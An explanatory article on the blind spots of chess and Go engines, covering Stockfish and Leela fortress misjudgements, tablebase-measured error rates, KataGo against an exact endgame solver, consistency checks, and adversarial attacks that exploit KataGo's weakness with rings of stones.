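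After 46 moves, Stockfish, playing White, had a rook against Leela's bishop and extra pawn. It was attacking Leela's king and about to win a pawn. According to The Spectator, Stockfish evaluated the position as essentially won. At move 47 it put a knight on f5, in Black's half of the board. Leela took the knight with its queen, and a white pawn took the queen. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop or knight 3, pawn 1), Leela was now seven points behind.

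But White's queen and rooks could not get into Black's position. Locked pawns closed the left side of the board. The recapture had opened the e-file, but it was blocked by a black pawn on e5, which was protected by another pawn and a bishop. Black had another well-protected pawn on the g-file. White's own pawns blocked the remaining files and most of the useful diagonals.

Stockfish moved its pieces around for 34 moves without a capture or a pawn move. At move 83 it gave up a rook for the pawn on e5, which restarted the fifty-move count, and then pushed a pawn two squares towards promotion. This gave its queen more room, but Leela's bishop and knight covered the squares where the queen could get in. After another 45 moves without progress, the game ended in a draw.

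People on the computer chess forum where Uski posted the game tested several engines on the position in which Leela gave up its queen. They used different computers and settings, so the times are only a rough guide.

| Engine | When it chose the sacrifice | Its score for White |
|---|---|---|
| Lc0 0.31.2 | almost at once | 1.0 after 10 minutes |
| Stockfish 16.1 | after over 4 minutes | 2.1 after nearly 9 minutes |
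| Stockfish 17.1 | after the user had played through later moves | 3.1 after about 5 minutes |
| Obsidian 15 and later | quickly | about 3 |
| Crystal, 2024 version | within seconds | 0.1 after 27 minutes |

Leela and Stockfish calculate their scores differently. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) warns that differences in evaluation by the two engines aren't directly comparable, so Leela's 1.0 isn't necessarily a third of Stockfish's 3.1.

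Leela was clearly better at finding the move, but after examining 12 million positions it still evaluated the position as somewhat better for White, not as a simple draw. In Uski's own test, an earlier version scored the sacrifice at 0.85 for White and the next-best move at 8.27. With a gap that large, an engine can choose the right move without evaluating the fortress accurately.

Given a few minutes, Stockfish 16.1 found the sacrifice, though it still evaluated the resulting position as a large advantage for White. As Black, it might have drawn the game too. Crystal, which is based on Stockfish, came nearest to the correct evaluation, so alpha-beta search doesn't prevent an engine from recognising this fortress. Ordinary Stockfish probably lacks a fortress detector because fortresses are rare and the extra code would do little to win games.

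These versions are no longer current. Nobody seems to have published the same test on Stockfish 18 or 19. Stockfish 19 may do better here, because its network was trained partly on Leela's scores.

### Leela on other fortresses

Leela doesn't judge fortresses reliably, despite one good game. Zahavy and colleagues describe a 2021 study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, who tested several Leela networks on fortresses and on versions with pieces added or removed. Even the best network failed on some of them after a million visits. Often the search had hardly explored the correct move, and in other cases Leela found the move but still misjudged the position. It did better when Steingrimsson considered several of its top moves instead of only the first, and guided it through the stages of the solution.

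Players still report blocked positions that Leela misjudges as badly as Stockfish does. Leela isn't always better at unusual positions that people compose, either. Maharaj and colleagues found that Stockfish did better than Leela on Plaskett's puzzle, a famous endgame study.

The transformer results suggest that later networks may have improved on those of 2021. A proper test would run current versions of Leela and Stockfish on the same large set of fortresses, mixed with enough similar-looking wins that an engine couldn't score well by calling every position a draw.

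### What composed positions can show

A single composed position is enough to show that an engine has a weakness. If the position is a certain draw and the engine still scores it as a win after a long search, the engine is wrong, however unlikely the position is to arise in a game. If a second engine makes the same mistake, the two share at least that failure. The versions of Stockfish and AlphaZero that Zahavy and colleagues tested both made this mistake on the Penrose position.

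Total scores on a set of puzzles are much less informative about whether engines share blind spots. Stockfish 15 failed on about 23 of the 53 positions in the Penrose set, and AlphaZero on about 29. Both engines could have failed on the same 23 positions, or they could have had no failures in common, since 23 and 29 add up to 52, less than the total of 53. Measuring the overlap requires the results for each position.

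Composed positions also can't show how often engines make these mistakes, because people choose them to fool engines. One variation on the simple fortress at the start of this section gives White nine bishops on light squares, which is impossible in a real game. Copeland says that he picked positions that people grasp quickly but that are hard for engines, and that the results vary with the engine and how long it searches.

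The choice of positions can also favour one engine over another. Zahavy and colleagues used 560 puzzles from the website Lichess that Stockfish 15 had failed to solve with a very short search. With 20 minutes per move, Stockfish solved 99.9% of them, compared with 93.7% for AlphaZero. But Lichess had used Stockfish to check the solutions, so puzzles that Stockfish gets wrong even after a long search would be unlikely to be included.

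The two games between Leela and Stockfish show that fortresses also arise without being composed. But people published these games because they were remarkable, so they don't give a frequency either. To measure one, researchers need positions that nobody selected for difficulty and a reliable way to know the true results. Tablebases provide those results for small endgames. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) used them to count Leela's mistakes with three and four pieces on the board.

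## Engine errors measured against perfect play

A tablebase gives the true result of every position it covers, so researchers can use one to count two engines' mistakes without trusting either one. In positions that tablebases don't cover, researchers can't tell from a disagreement between Stockfish and Leela which engine is wrong, and when the engines agree, both could be wrong.

### How a tablebase finds the true result

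A program builds a tablebase by working backwards from checkmate. It lists every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces and marks those in which Black is checkmated. Next it marks the positions in which White can checkmate in one move, then those in which every Black move leads to a marked position. It keeps working backwards in this way until it finds no new positions to mark. It does the same for Black's wins, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program needs the smaller tablebases first.

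Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first free tablebase for all seven-piece positions in 2018, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* on the chess site Lichess. Nobody has completed an eight-piece tablebase.

In the chess studies below, a move counts as a mistake only if it worsens the result under perfect play. A slower win doesn't count, nor does a bad evaluation that still leads to a move that preserves the result.

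### Leela with three, four and five pieces

Haque and colleagues tested Leela on nine types of ending with three or four pieces, including the kings. They used every position in which the player to move could spoil a win or a draw, about 20.7 million in all, and counted mirror images as one position. In a master's thesis, Haque (2021) added a random 1% sample of positions from a harder ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen.

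The table gives Leela's mistakes per million positions.

| Pieces | Positions | No search | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 54,031 | 93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 20.6 million | 2,306 | 35 | 12 | 4 |
| Five (one ending) | 830,716 | 18,573 | 857 | 516 | 278 |

With a search of 1,600 visits, Leela made only 89 mistakes in all the four-piece positions. But search can't fully replace training. An early Leela network erred in 10% of these positions without search and in 0.39% with 1,600 visits, still more than the fully trained network's 0.23% without search.

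In most of the four-piece endings, Leela spoiled wins more often than draws. The main exception was queen against rook, where its network misplayed 2% of the draws and 0.15% of the wins. In the five-piece ending, Leela without search also misplayed draws more often than wins (5.2% compared with 1.1%).

Haque and colleagues also sorted the positions by distance to checkmate, measured either for the winning side or after the losing move that holds out longest. The network made more mistakes at distances with few positions, even when checkmate was close. This fits the idea that networks do badly on positions that are rare in their training, but nobody had counted how often these positions came up in Leela's training games. In queen against rook, a search of 400 visits removed the mistakes when checkmate was close but left some when it was further away.

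In a few positions, Leela kept choosing the wrong move even with much more search. In one, White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, one step from becoming a queen, against a king on a5 and a rook on b4. Moving the king to d3 or d5 wins, but Leela chooses c3, which only draws. Its value network scores the position at 0.91 after the move to c3 and 0.85 after the move to d3. Leela switches to a winning move only after about 12,000 visits, 15 times as many as it used per move in training.

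More search can make an engine's move worse for a while. In a five-piece position that Haque describes, Leela's policy network picks a winning move, and the search chooses it too for the first 36 visits. The search then chooses moves that only draw until it has made more than 80,000 visits. A comparison of Leela's moves at 400 and 1,600 visits would therefore show it spoiling the win both times.

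### Stockfish and Leela on the same positions

Sadmine, Husna and Müller compared the two engines in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023). They used four three-piece endings, seven four-piece endings, and a 1% sample of the positions in six five-piece endings. The table shows the combined results for the engines running without search.

| Pieces | Positions | Stockfish's mistakes | Leela's mistakes |
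|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 151,772 | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| Four | 9.9 million | 1.48% | 0.88% |
| Five | 8.3 million | 1.63% | 1.69% |

Across all positions, Stockfish misplayed 1.47% of wins and 1.67% of draws, while Leela misplayed 1.32% of wins and 1.07% of draws. Draws were slightly harder than wins for Stockfish and slightly easier for Leela, although this varied a lot between endings.

Both engines had the most trouble with a bishop and knight against a pawn. This ending made up a fifth of the five-piece positions but accounted for 62% of Stockfish's five-piece mistakes and 39% of Leela's.

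In other endings, Stockfish and Leela went wrong in different ways. In winning positions with a queen and rook against a pawn, White could capture the pawn in 87% of the positions that Stockfish misplayed, but in only 57.5% of those it played correctly. For Leela the shares were 51% and 58%. Stockfish's problem may be stalemate, because the game is a draw if White takes the pawn and leaves the black king with no legal move. Sadmine and colleagues conclude that Leela makes fewer mistakes than Stockfish when the pawn is under attack. Across the eight endings they checked, Leela made about 30,200 such mistakes and Stockfish about 34,100, but Leela made more in five of the eight, including this one (about 5,400 to Stockfish's 2,100).

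These figures are weak evidence of how either engine plays at full strength. Sadmine and colleagues set both to a rating of 2,850, the highest that Stockfish's rating option then offered. Haque notes that Stockfish is programmed to play some weaker moves at its lower skill levels, and if the rating option works the same way, some of the mistakes in the table are artificial. Stockfish also has no policy network, and Sadmine and colleagues don't explain how they got a move from it without search. Leela seems to have been weaker than in the earlier study, too. With a queen on each side, its network made 21,396 mistakes, compared with 3,075 in the earlier study on a similar number of positions.

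The researchers then let each engine search 400 positions before choosing a move in four groups of four-piece positions. Both made far fewer mistakes than without search, and Leela stayed ahead by a smaller margin. But Leela had already been ahead in all four groups without search, and giving both engines the same number of positions is a poor way to compare them because they work at such different speeds.

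### How many mistakes the two engines share

Neither study reports how many positions both engines get wrong. Haque and colleagues tested only Leela. Sadmine and colleagues separated the four-piece positions that only Stockfish misplayed from those that only Leela misplayed, but they used the two groups to compare how serious the mistakes were by the engines' own evaluations and didn't publish the counts.

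The missing number would complete a two-by-two table. Here it is for winning positions with a rook against a pawn, with x for the number of positions that both engines misplayed:

| | Leela wrong | Leela right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish wrong | x | 39,490 − x | 39,490 |
| Stockfish right | 13,028 − x | 1,058,288 + x | 1,071,316 |
| Total | 13,028 | 1,097,778 | 1,110,806 |

The published totals are consistent with any number of positions from 0 to 13,028 that both engines got wrong. If their errors were independent, that number would be about 39,490 × 13,028 / 1,110,806, or 463, and Stockfish would play correctly in 96% of the positions that Leela got wrong. If the number were 6,514, Stockfish would fail in half of them. That would be 14 times the number expected by chance, with a correlation of 0.27 between the engines' errors.

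In some endings, the totals limit how much the engines' mistakes can overlap. With a queen and rook against a pawn, Leela misplayed 10,634 wins and Stockfish 2,388. Even if Leela also misplayed all 2,388, Stockfish would have been right in about 78% of the positions Leela got wrong. So their mistakes were far from identical, though they could still overlap much more than they would by chance.

Shared mistakes should be counted separately for each ending. If the two engines' errors were independent within every group of four-piece wins or draws, the engines would share about 1,960 mistakes. Pooling the groups and using only the overall error rates would give an expected count of about 1,290. The 50% excess would arise only because both engines do worse in some groups than in others. Difficulty also varies within an ending, so it would help to compare positions with the same distance to checkmate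 and the same number of correct moves.

Counting shared mistakes would be most useful with both engines searching at full strength, because mistakes are then so rare that few would overlap by chance. If Stockfish made 89 mistakes in the 20.6 million four-piece positions, as Leela did with 1,600 visits, and the two engines' mistakes were independent, the expected number of shared mistakes would be 0.0004. Even two or three would mean that the engines tend to fail on the same positions, whether because they share a flaw or because those positions are exceptionally hard.

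### KataGo against an exact solver

Go has no equivalent of a chess tablebase, because the board fills up as the game goes on. But some endgames split into small regions that don't affect each other. An exact solver can work out each region separately, then combine the results mathematically to find the best move on the whole board.

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 problems from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so even the smallest mistake loses the game. The test also included versions of the problems with the regions more clearly separated, 126 positions from perfectly played continuations, and 371 positions from simplified versions of one large problem. The table shows how often KataGo's strong network chose a winning move, averaged over five runs.

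| Positions | No search | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 from perfect play | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 from simplified versions | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while most of the original problems have only one or two.

More search didn't reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the limit to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. One problem has a single winning move, to which the policy network gives a probability of 10%. In a talk on this research, Haque and colleagues report that KataGo searched up to 200,000 visits without choosing it. KataGo estimated White's chance of winning at 30–34%, although White wins with correct play.

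KataGo also played out 120 of the positions as White against the solver, winning 109 and losing 11 (Husna, 2024, *Analyzing KataGo*). The solver won all 120 as White. KataGo used 100 visits per move according to Husna's thesis and 500 according to the later paper, so a longer search might have won some of the 11 games it lost.

Husna and Müller found that KataGo makes mistakes in long corridors of empty points, where several moves have almost the same value, and often plays a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. The error is usually a point or less, much smaller than losing a ring of stones, so it changes the result only when the game is that close.

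These problems are hard for people too. According to Husna, Berlekamp once beat one of Japan's champions from an endgame he had set up, then swapped colours and beat him again.

The study tested only KataGo, so it can't show whether other Go programs miss the same moves. But the solver is an independent check on KataGo, because it calculates the result rather than learning from games.

### Connect Four and Chomp

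Exact solutions have revealed errors in strong programs before. When John Romein and Henri Bal solved the board game awari, they checked the moves of two top programs that people had assumed were almost perfect. The programs had played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, a result cited by Husna and Müller.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) ran a similar test in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, using small AlphaZero-style programs they had trained. One played Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. The first player can always win by opening in the middle column.

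In 60 games against itself, the program never played perfectly. It chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time, but this figure can't be compared with the chess results, because Kong and colleagues also count a slower win as a miss. In one of the printed games, the first player gives away the win on the first move by playing near the edge. The result under perfect play then changes four more times as each side gives back what it gained from the other's mistake, and the first player eventually wins.

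This also affects what such a program learns. In 814 positions from these games, the player to move was theoretically lost, but went on to win from 117 of them (14%). Training on those wins teaches the program to rate lost positions as good. The correct result would fix this error, but the game doesn't reach it because both sides misjudge the position.

In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On a square board, the first player can win by leaving only the top row and the left column, then copying in one whatever the opponent does in the other. The program follows this strategy in the printed games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. The strategy doesn't work on 9×10 and 10×11 boards, and in all 120 games there, the program's first move gave up a winning position.

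Kong and colleagues then added the solver's best moves to the training. On the 10×11 board, the program played all 60 games perfectly, so its network could learn the right moves even though self-play hadn't taught them. But it still chose correctly in only 29 of 35 random positions, which suggests that it had mainly learned the positions that come up in perfect games. The extra training helped less in Connect Four, where the program played none of its 60 games perfectly.

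Kong and colleagues call the original programs strong but tested them only in self-play and on random positions. Each Chomp program learned from about 7,000 games, compared with 4.2 million in KataGo's first main run. Longer training might remove many of these mistakes, so the experiment is better evidence of how self-play can produce mistakes than of how often superhuman engines make them.

### From small endgames to full games

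These error rates do not necessarily apply to full games of chess. With 1,600 visits, Leela's error rate was about 65 times as high in the five-piece ending as in the four-piece ones. Part of this increase may come from the choice of ending, but the result gives no reason to expect the low four-piece rate to hold with 20 or 30 pieces on the board. The small endings also lack the long chains of locked pawns that make many fortresses hard for engines.

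In practice, an engine can avoid these mistakes by looking up small endings in a tablebase. The mistakes matter as a sample of how engines fail, but the sample doesn't represent real games well, because a tablebase gives every legal position equal weight, however unlikely it is to arise. For example, Lichess's partial eight-piece tablebase holds only about 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but Lichess estimates that these include about half of the eight-piece endings players reach.

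## Positions on which Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero disagree

Most chess positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, so nobody knows their true results. But if Stockfish evaluates a position as a win for White and Leela evaluates it as a draw, at least one of them is wrong.

Two engines can agree about a position and both be wrong, so counting their disagreements gives only a minimum error rate. Suppose they predict different results for 3% of the positions in some collection. At least one engine is wrong about each of these positions, so their error rates must add up to at least 3%, and the worse engine must be wrong at least 1.5% of the time. The engines could also make the same wrong prediction for another 10% of the collection, and comparing them would not reveal those errors.

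Sometimes both engines are wrong when they disagree. For example, one may predict a win for White and the other a win for Black when the position is a draw.

### Why the scores aren't directly comparable

Chess engines usually report a score in hundredths of a pawn rather than a predicted result. *Matilda* (2026) notes that Stockfish and Leela both do this, although they value positions differently. Stockfish's evaluation is tied to material, while Leela's comes from a learned estimate of the chance of winning.

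The distance between two scores is also a poor measure of disagreement. The winning chances that Maharaj and colleagues list beside Stockfish's scores fit this formula, where s is the score in pawns:

1 / (1 + 10^(−s/4))

By this formula, raising the score from −2 to +2 increases the chance of winning from 24% to 76%, but raising it from +2 to +6 increases that chance only to 97%. If two engines' scores are four pawns apart, they may favor different sides, or they may favor the same side, one more strongly than the other.

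No single formula for converting scores to winning chances works for every engine and version. The one used here converts a score of 3 to 85%, whereas Monroe and Chalmers convert it to more than 99%. Park (2026) points out in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* that Stockfish's own conversion also depends on the material left on the board.

Some of the difference remains even after both scores are converted to a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). According to *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Leela gives exactly +1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, while Stockfish's conversion gives +1 whenever a win is likely enough. The two engines could therefore be equally confident about a position but score it 0.95 and 1. Counting the positions where the engines predict different results is safer than measuring the gap between their scores.

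### How much Stockfish has learned from Leela

Stockfish's first neural network, in 2020, learned to predict the scores that Stockfish's own handwritten formula would give after a moderately deep search, with no involvement from Leela. In early 2021, the two projects promised to work together on open data. A post on the Leela Chess Zero blog says its author was tempted to train a Stockfish-type network on Leela's data as an April Fools' joke.

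On 14 June 2021, Stockfish began using a network trained on Leela's data, as Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that day. For version 14, the Stockfish project combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. It still used Leela's data for Stockfish 16, and the announcement of Stockfish 17 called this data "essential" for training the networks.

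Stockfish 18 introduced a training system that can handle more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. For Stockfish 19, a strong Leela network rescored all the training positions. In six years, Stockfish's training went from using none of Leela's evaluations to depending on them throughout.

Stockfish's network is much smaller than Leela's, so it can't reproduce everything that Leela's has learned. The training can pass on some of Leela's misjudgements, but it should also correct some of Stockfish's own, and either effect could make the engines agree more often. Other changes can also bring them closer. The project says that Stockfish 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, and it credits improvements to the search, including one that adjusts evaluations according to patterns found while searching. A fall in the number of disagreements therefore doesn't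 show how much is due to better judgement and how much to shared mistakes.

### Plaskett's puzzle

In 1987, the grandmaster James Plaskett showed an endgame study by Gijs van Breukelen to players at a tournament in Brussels. Several leading grandmasters failed to solve it, but Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, worked out the answer during a break in the park.

White is behind in material but can win by force. White gives two knight checks, then a bishop check that lets the black king capture the knight, and only then promotes a pawn to a queen. The original study has a flaw that lets Black avoid checkmate, although White still wins. In the corrected version, one black knight is on a different square and White can force checkmate in 15 moves.

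Maharaj and colleagues gave the original to Stockfish 14 and the corrected version to both engines:

| Engine | Version of the puzzle | Search | Best score for White | Winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | original | depth 30, about 1 minute | −2.84 | not in its top five |
| Stockfish 14 | original | depth 39, 18 minutes | +3.99 | first choice |
| Stockfish 14 | corrected | depth 37, 24 minutes | checkmate in 15 | first choice |
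| Leela | corrected | 60 million positions | −4.67 | fourth |

Stockfish took so long because it doesn't search unpromising-looking moves to the full depth it reports. The bishop check gives up a knight when White is already behind, so Stockfish probably put it near the end of its list of moves. In the corrected puzzle, the checkmate is 30 half-moves away, but Stockfish found it only at a reported depth of 37.

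Leela's policy network gave the winning first move a probability of 7.4%, compared with 15.8% for a knight move that captures a pawn. The search widened this gap, spending 92.5% of its 60 million positions on the capture and 7.4% on the winning move. In Leela's predicted line after the winning move, White follows the solution for two moves, but then promotes the pawn without first giving the bishop check and ends up losing. The bishop check looks bad until the search reaches the checkmate, so the search had little to guide it toward that move.

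When the researchers played the first move for Leela, it found the checkmate after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. In its failed attempt, Leela had searched about 4.4 million positions after that move (7.4% of 60 million), so it may have been close to finding the checkmate.

Still, Maharaj and colleagues estimate that Leela had 34 times as much computing power for the puzzle as Stockfish needed to solve it. They based the comparison on a major engine tournament in March 2021, in which Stockfish examined about a thousand positions for each one that Leela examined.

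The puzzle also shows that agreement between engines can mislead. At depth 30, Stockfish and Leela both gave Black a large advantage, so anyone who used one to check the other would have become more confident in the wrong answer. The disagreement after Stockfish changed its evaluation was useful, and the forced checkmate showed that Stockfish was right.

Stockfish 14 had learned partly from Leela's evaluations. A different search can therefore still correct a mistake that both networks make, at least when the correction is a long forced win. This evidence comes from only one puzzle, which people use because it is so hard. In the fortress game of April 2025, Leela was the engine that quickly found the right move, so neither engine can be trusted every time they disagree.

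### Where AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 differed most

Stockfish 8, which was developed separately from AlphaZero, evaluated positions with a handwritten formula. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the numbers inside AlphaZero's network could predict this formula's score. They fitted a weighted sum of the numbers from a layer halfway through the network, using about 100,000 positions, and tested it on 30,000 others.

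The weighted sum accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's scores, although AlphaZero had learned only from its own games. Two engines can therefore judge positions in broadly similar ways without sharing training data. Much of this similarity probably arises simply because both are good at chess.

Among the 0.05% of test positions where the prediction was furthest from Stockfish's score, the prediction was more favourable to White in 12. White could capture Black's queen in all 12. The differences were largest halfway through an exchange of queens.

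For example, suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White can take back. A count of the pieces puts White a queen behind, but the recapture will make the material level again. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to account for this because Stockfish keeps searching until such exchanges are over. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of one, so its network has to account for the recapture.

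Neither engine is necessarily wrong about these positions. McGrath and colleagues compared Stockfish's score without search to a prediction from part of AlphaZero's network, not the two engines' evaluations after search. Some of the other differences may be failures of the weighted sum. A researcher who wants to find blind spots this way should let both engines search first, or the list of disagreements will include many half-finished exchanges.

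### Agreement between current versions

In a rare comparison of recent versions, Park checked Stockfish 18 against Leela 0.32.1 on 1,661 opening positions that people often reach on Lichess. The check was part of a study of how people perform in positions that engines rate as equal. Stockfish scored each position within a tenth of a pawn of equality at depth 28, and its score had stayed fairly stable as the search deepened. Leela, searching 800 positions each time, agreed with Stockfish on 1,660 of the 1,661.

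This is reassuring about popular openings but is weak evidence about blind spots, because Park selected positions with steady, near-equal Stockfish scores. Park left out another 5,804 popular positions that had scored within half a pawn of equality in a short search, because a deeper search put them more than a tenth of a pawn from equality or because the score changed too much between depths. Those would have been a harder test. The two engines also aren't independent, since Stockfish 18 learned from Leela's evaluations.

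Nobody seems to have published a similar count for current versions on ordinary middlegame positions. A good test would take random positions from games, run a long search on each with both engines, and count how often one engine evaluates the position as a win and the other as a draw. Much longer searches could then settle some disagreements. The count would still miss positions where both engines are wrong.

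### Checking an engine against itself

A researcher can find some errors with only one engine. If White and Black swap all their pieces, the board is mirrored to match, and the turn passes to the other player, the position is the same except for the colours. If an engine gives the player to move a 90% chance of winning before the swap and 50% after it, at least one of those estimates must be wrong.

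In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr use this check, which they call position mirroring, and three others. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. The evaluation should also hardly change after the engine's recommended move. If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the evaluation, because the remaining pieces move the same way in every direction.

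The first three checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, and the last used 200,000 random positions with eight pieces. Leela used 400 visits. Stockfish 15.1 examined about 81,000 positions each time, which made it about as strong as Leela at that setting. The table shows how often the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 or 0.5 on the scale from −1 to +1, where 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win.

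| Check | Leela, over 0.25 | Leela, over 0.5 | Stockfish, over 0.25 | Stockfish, over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 0.6% | 0.09% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Recommended move | 0.2% | 0.03% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Only legal move | 0.05% | 0.01% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Colours swapped | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

Leela's lower rates don't show that it judges positions better. Stockfish's conversion exaggerates differences because it readily reports a win or loss as certain. Leela's result with swapped colours may also come from how the program presents the board to its network. McGrath and colleagues describe how AlphaZero always shows its network the position from the side of the player to move. If Leela does the same, its network receives almost identical inputs before and after the swap and would almost certainly pass the test.

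Leela's failures are rare but can be serious. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could now force checkmate.

More search reduces failures, but slowly. Without search, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after its own recommended move in 11.2% of positions. This fell to 0.2% with 400 visits and 0.03% with 3,200. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 visits cut failures to between a third and about a seventh of their previous number, depending on the size of change counted.

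Random testing also misses many positions that Leela evaluates inconsistently. A genetic algorithm finds more of them by keeping the positions whose evaluation changes most when the board is rotated, combining and altering them, and repeating the process. With 1,600 visits, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.75 in 0.01% of random positions and in up to 0.2% of the positions found this way.

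How much Stockfish searched also mattered more than how well it evaluated positions. With its old handwritten formula, Stockfish had to search about 4.1 million positions to match Leela's strength, and it then failed most of the checks less often than the version with a neural network. It lost this advantage when the researchers cut its search to 81,000 positions. On rotated and reflected boards, its evaluation then changed by more than 0.25 in 12.4% of cases, up from 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the neural version.

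However, a search of 81,000 positions would take Stockfish less than a tenth of a second on an ordinary processor at the speed it reached on Plaskett's puzzle. The table is therefore weak evidence of how Stockfish behaves in serious analysis.

### Whether Stockfish's inconsistencies last

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) tested longer searches in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*. They first repeated an experiment by Méndez and colleagues, who had run similar checks on Stockfish 15 at a depth of only 10 half-moves. The inconsistencies reappeared, and with swapped colours, about 10% of positions failed even the most lenient version of the test, which ignores differences of up to a pawn.

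But that collection included random positions and composed checkmates. When the researchers reflected the board in 21,000 positions from Lichess games, at a depth of 20, the evaluation almost never changed by more than about a third of a pawn. The other checks gave similar results. Greater depth didn't help by itself, because on the original collection it made failures more common when the colours were swapped.

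Stockfish's inconsistencies can disappear as it searches deeper. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, it gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns at a depth of 20. After a colour swap, it gave Black, who now had the same position, an advantage of 2.17. The two evaluations were close again at a depth of 21, differed at 22 and 24, and stayed close from 25 to 30. Martin and colleagues also gave Stockfish up to 15 minutes on each of 200 realistic positions, and every inconsistency had disappeared by the end.

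The researchers traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish lists legal moves. This order affects which lines the engine searches deeply, and mirroring the board changes it. When they changed the program to list the moves of the original and mirrored positions in matching order, most of the differences disappeared.

Martin and colleagues conclude that this is a normal feature of the search, not a programming error. A user who stops the search at the wrong depth still gets a bad evaluation, but an error that appears or disappears depending on the order of the moves isn't a blind spot in the sense of a consistent misjudgement.

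Consistency checks are much worse at finding errors that an engine makes consistently. An engine that mistakes a fortress for a win for White will probably mistake the colour-swapped fortress for a win for Black, and so pass the colour-swap test. It may also pass the recommended-move test, because neither side can make progress and the score hardly changes from move to move. Rybka's steady score for the fortress from the Petrosian–Hazai game was an error of this kind.

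## Which mistakes people share with engines

A consistency check won't find a mistake that an engine makes every time, and a second engine won't find it if it makes the same mistake. A person might find it, despite being a much weaker player, because people make different mistakes. How much this helps depends on which engine errors people can see and which they would make themselves. Nobody seems to have tested people and engines on the same large set of positions and counted the errors they share, so the evidence comes from several narrower experiments.

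### Mistakes that a novice avoids

The adversary that beats KataGo loses to almost anyone else. A Go novice on Wang et al.'s research team beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 points as White. In a month of public games on the KGS server, the adversary ranked only as a novice.

The adversary was at a disadvantage in its games against people because it used KataGo's network to predict their replies. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the attack works poorly even when transferred between versions of KataGo.

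The comparison is also a little unfair to KataGo, because the adversary had trained on about a million games against versions of KataGo that couldn't learn from their losses, and nobody can do that to a person. The public games show that people resist an attack designed for KataGo, but they might not resist one designed for them. In the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, one person imagined training an attacker against a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Another replied that any flaws it found would probably be ones that only a top grandmaster could exploit. That reply is a guess, but exploiting KataGo's weakness certainly doesn't take a top player.

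The mistake has little to do with what a person would consider difficult. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game that contained a ring of stones and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. The best moves, the liberties and which groups were alive all stayed the same, and the score changed by a point at most. A person would judge the two positions alike, but many versions of KataGo evaluate them very differently. KataGo's creator reports the same effect in many of the positions the adversary sets up.

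When KataGo plays itself from one hand-made position, it loses 40% of the time as Black. The position is simple for people because Black only has to keep connecting its groups, a rule a person can follow without looking ahead.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the plan's length causes the difficulty, because a single wrong reply loses the game for Black. For example, if Black needed 25 correct replies and had a 98% chance of getting each one right, it would win only 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, of the games. KataGo would then choose the right move in nearly every position, so a test of single moves would hardly detect the weakness.

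### Stones that should make no difference

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched automatically for simple mistakes. They took positions from recorded games and added either one stone or one stone of each colour, inside territory that one player already controlled. These stones are meaningless, so a good player should evaluate the position as before and play an equally good move. In one position, KataGo with 50 visits correctly kills a large white group. When two meaningless stones are added, KataGo instead saves four of its own stones and lets the white group live.

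The researchers used KataGo itself, with 800 visits, as an "examiner" to determine which stones are meaningless and which moves are mistakes. A stone counts as meaningless if it changes the examiner's estimate of the winning chances by no more than 10 percentage points compared with a pass. The attack succeeds if the engine's evaluation of the original position was roughly right but its evaluation of the altered one is wrong by at least 50 points, or if it now chooses a move that lowers its winning chances by at least 50 points.

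The extra stones could fool the examiner too, so Lan and colleagues gave it a hint: the best move from the original position. The examiner evaluates the altered position both normally and after this move, and keeps the higher estimate:

max(V, 1 − V′)

Here V is its normal estimate for the player to move, and V′ is its estimate for the opponent after the suggested move. With this hint, KataGo can act as examiner even in an attack on itself. But the hint helps only if the examiner evaluated the original position correctly. If it misjudges a ring both before and after the extra stones appear, the method can't detect the error.

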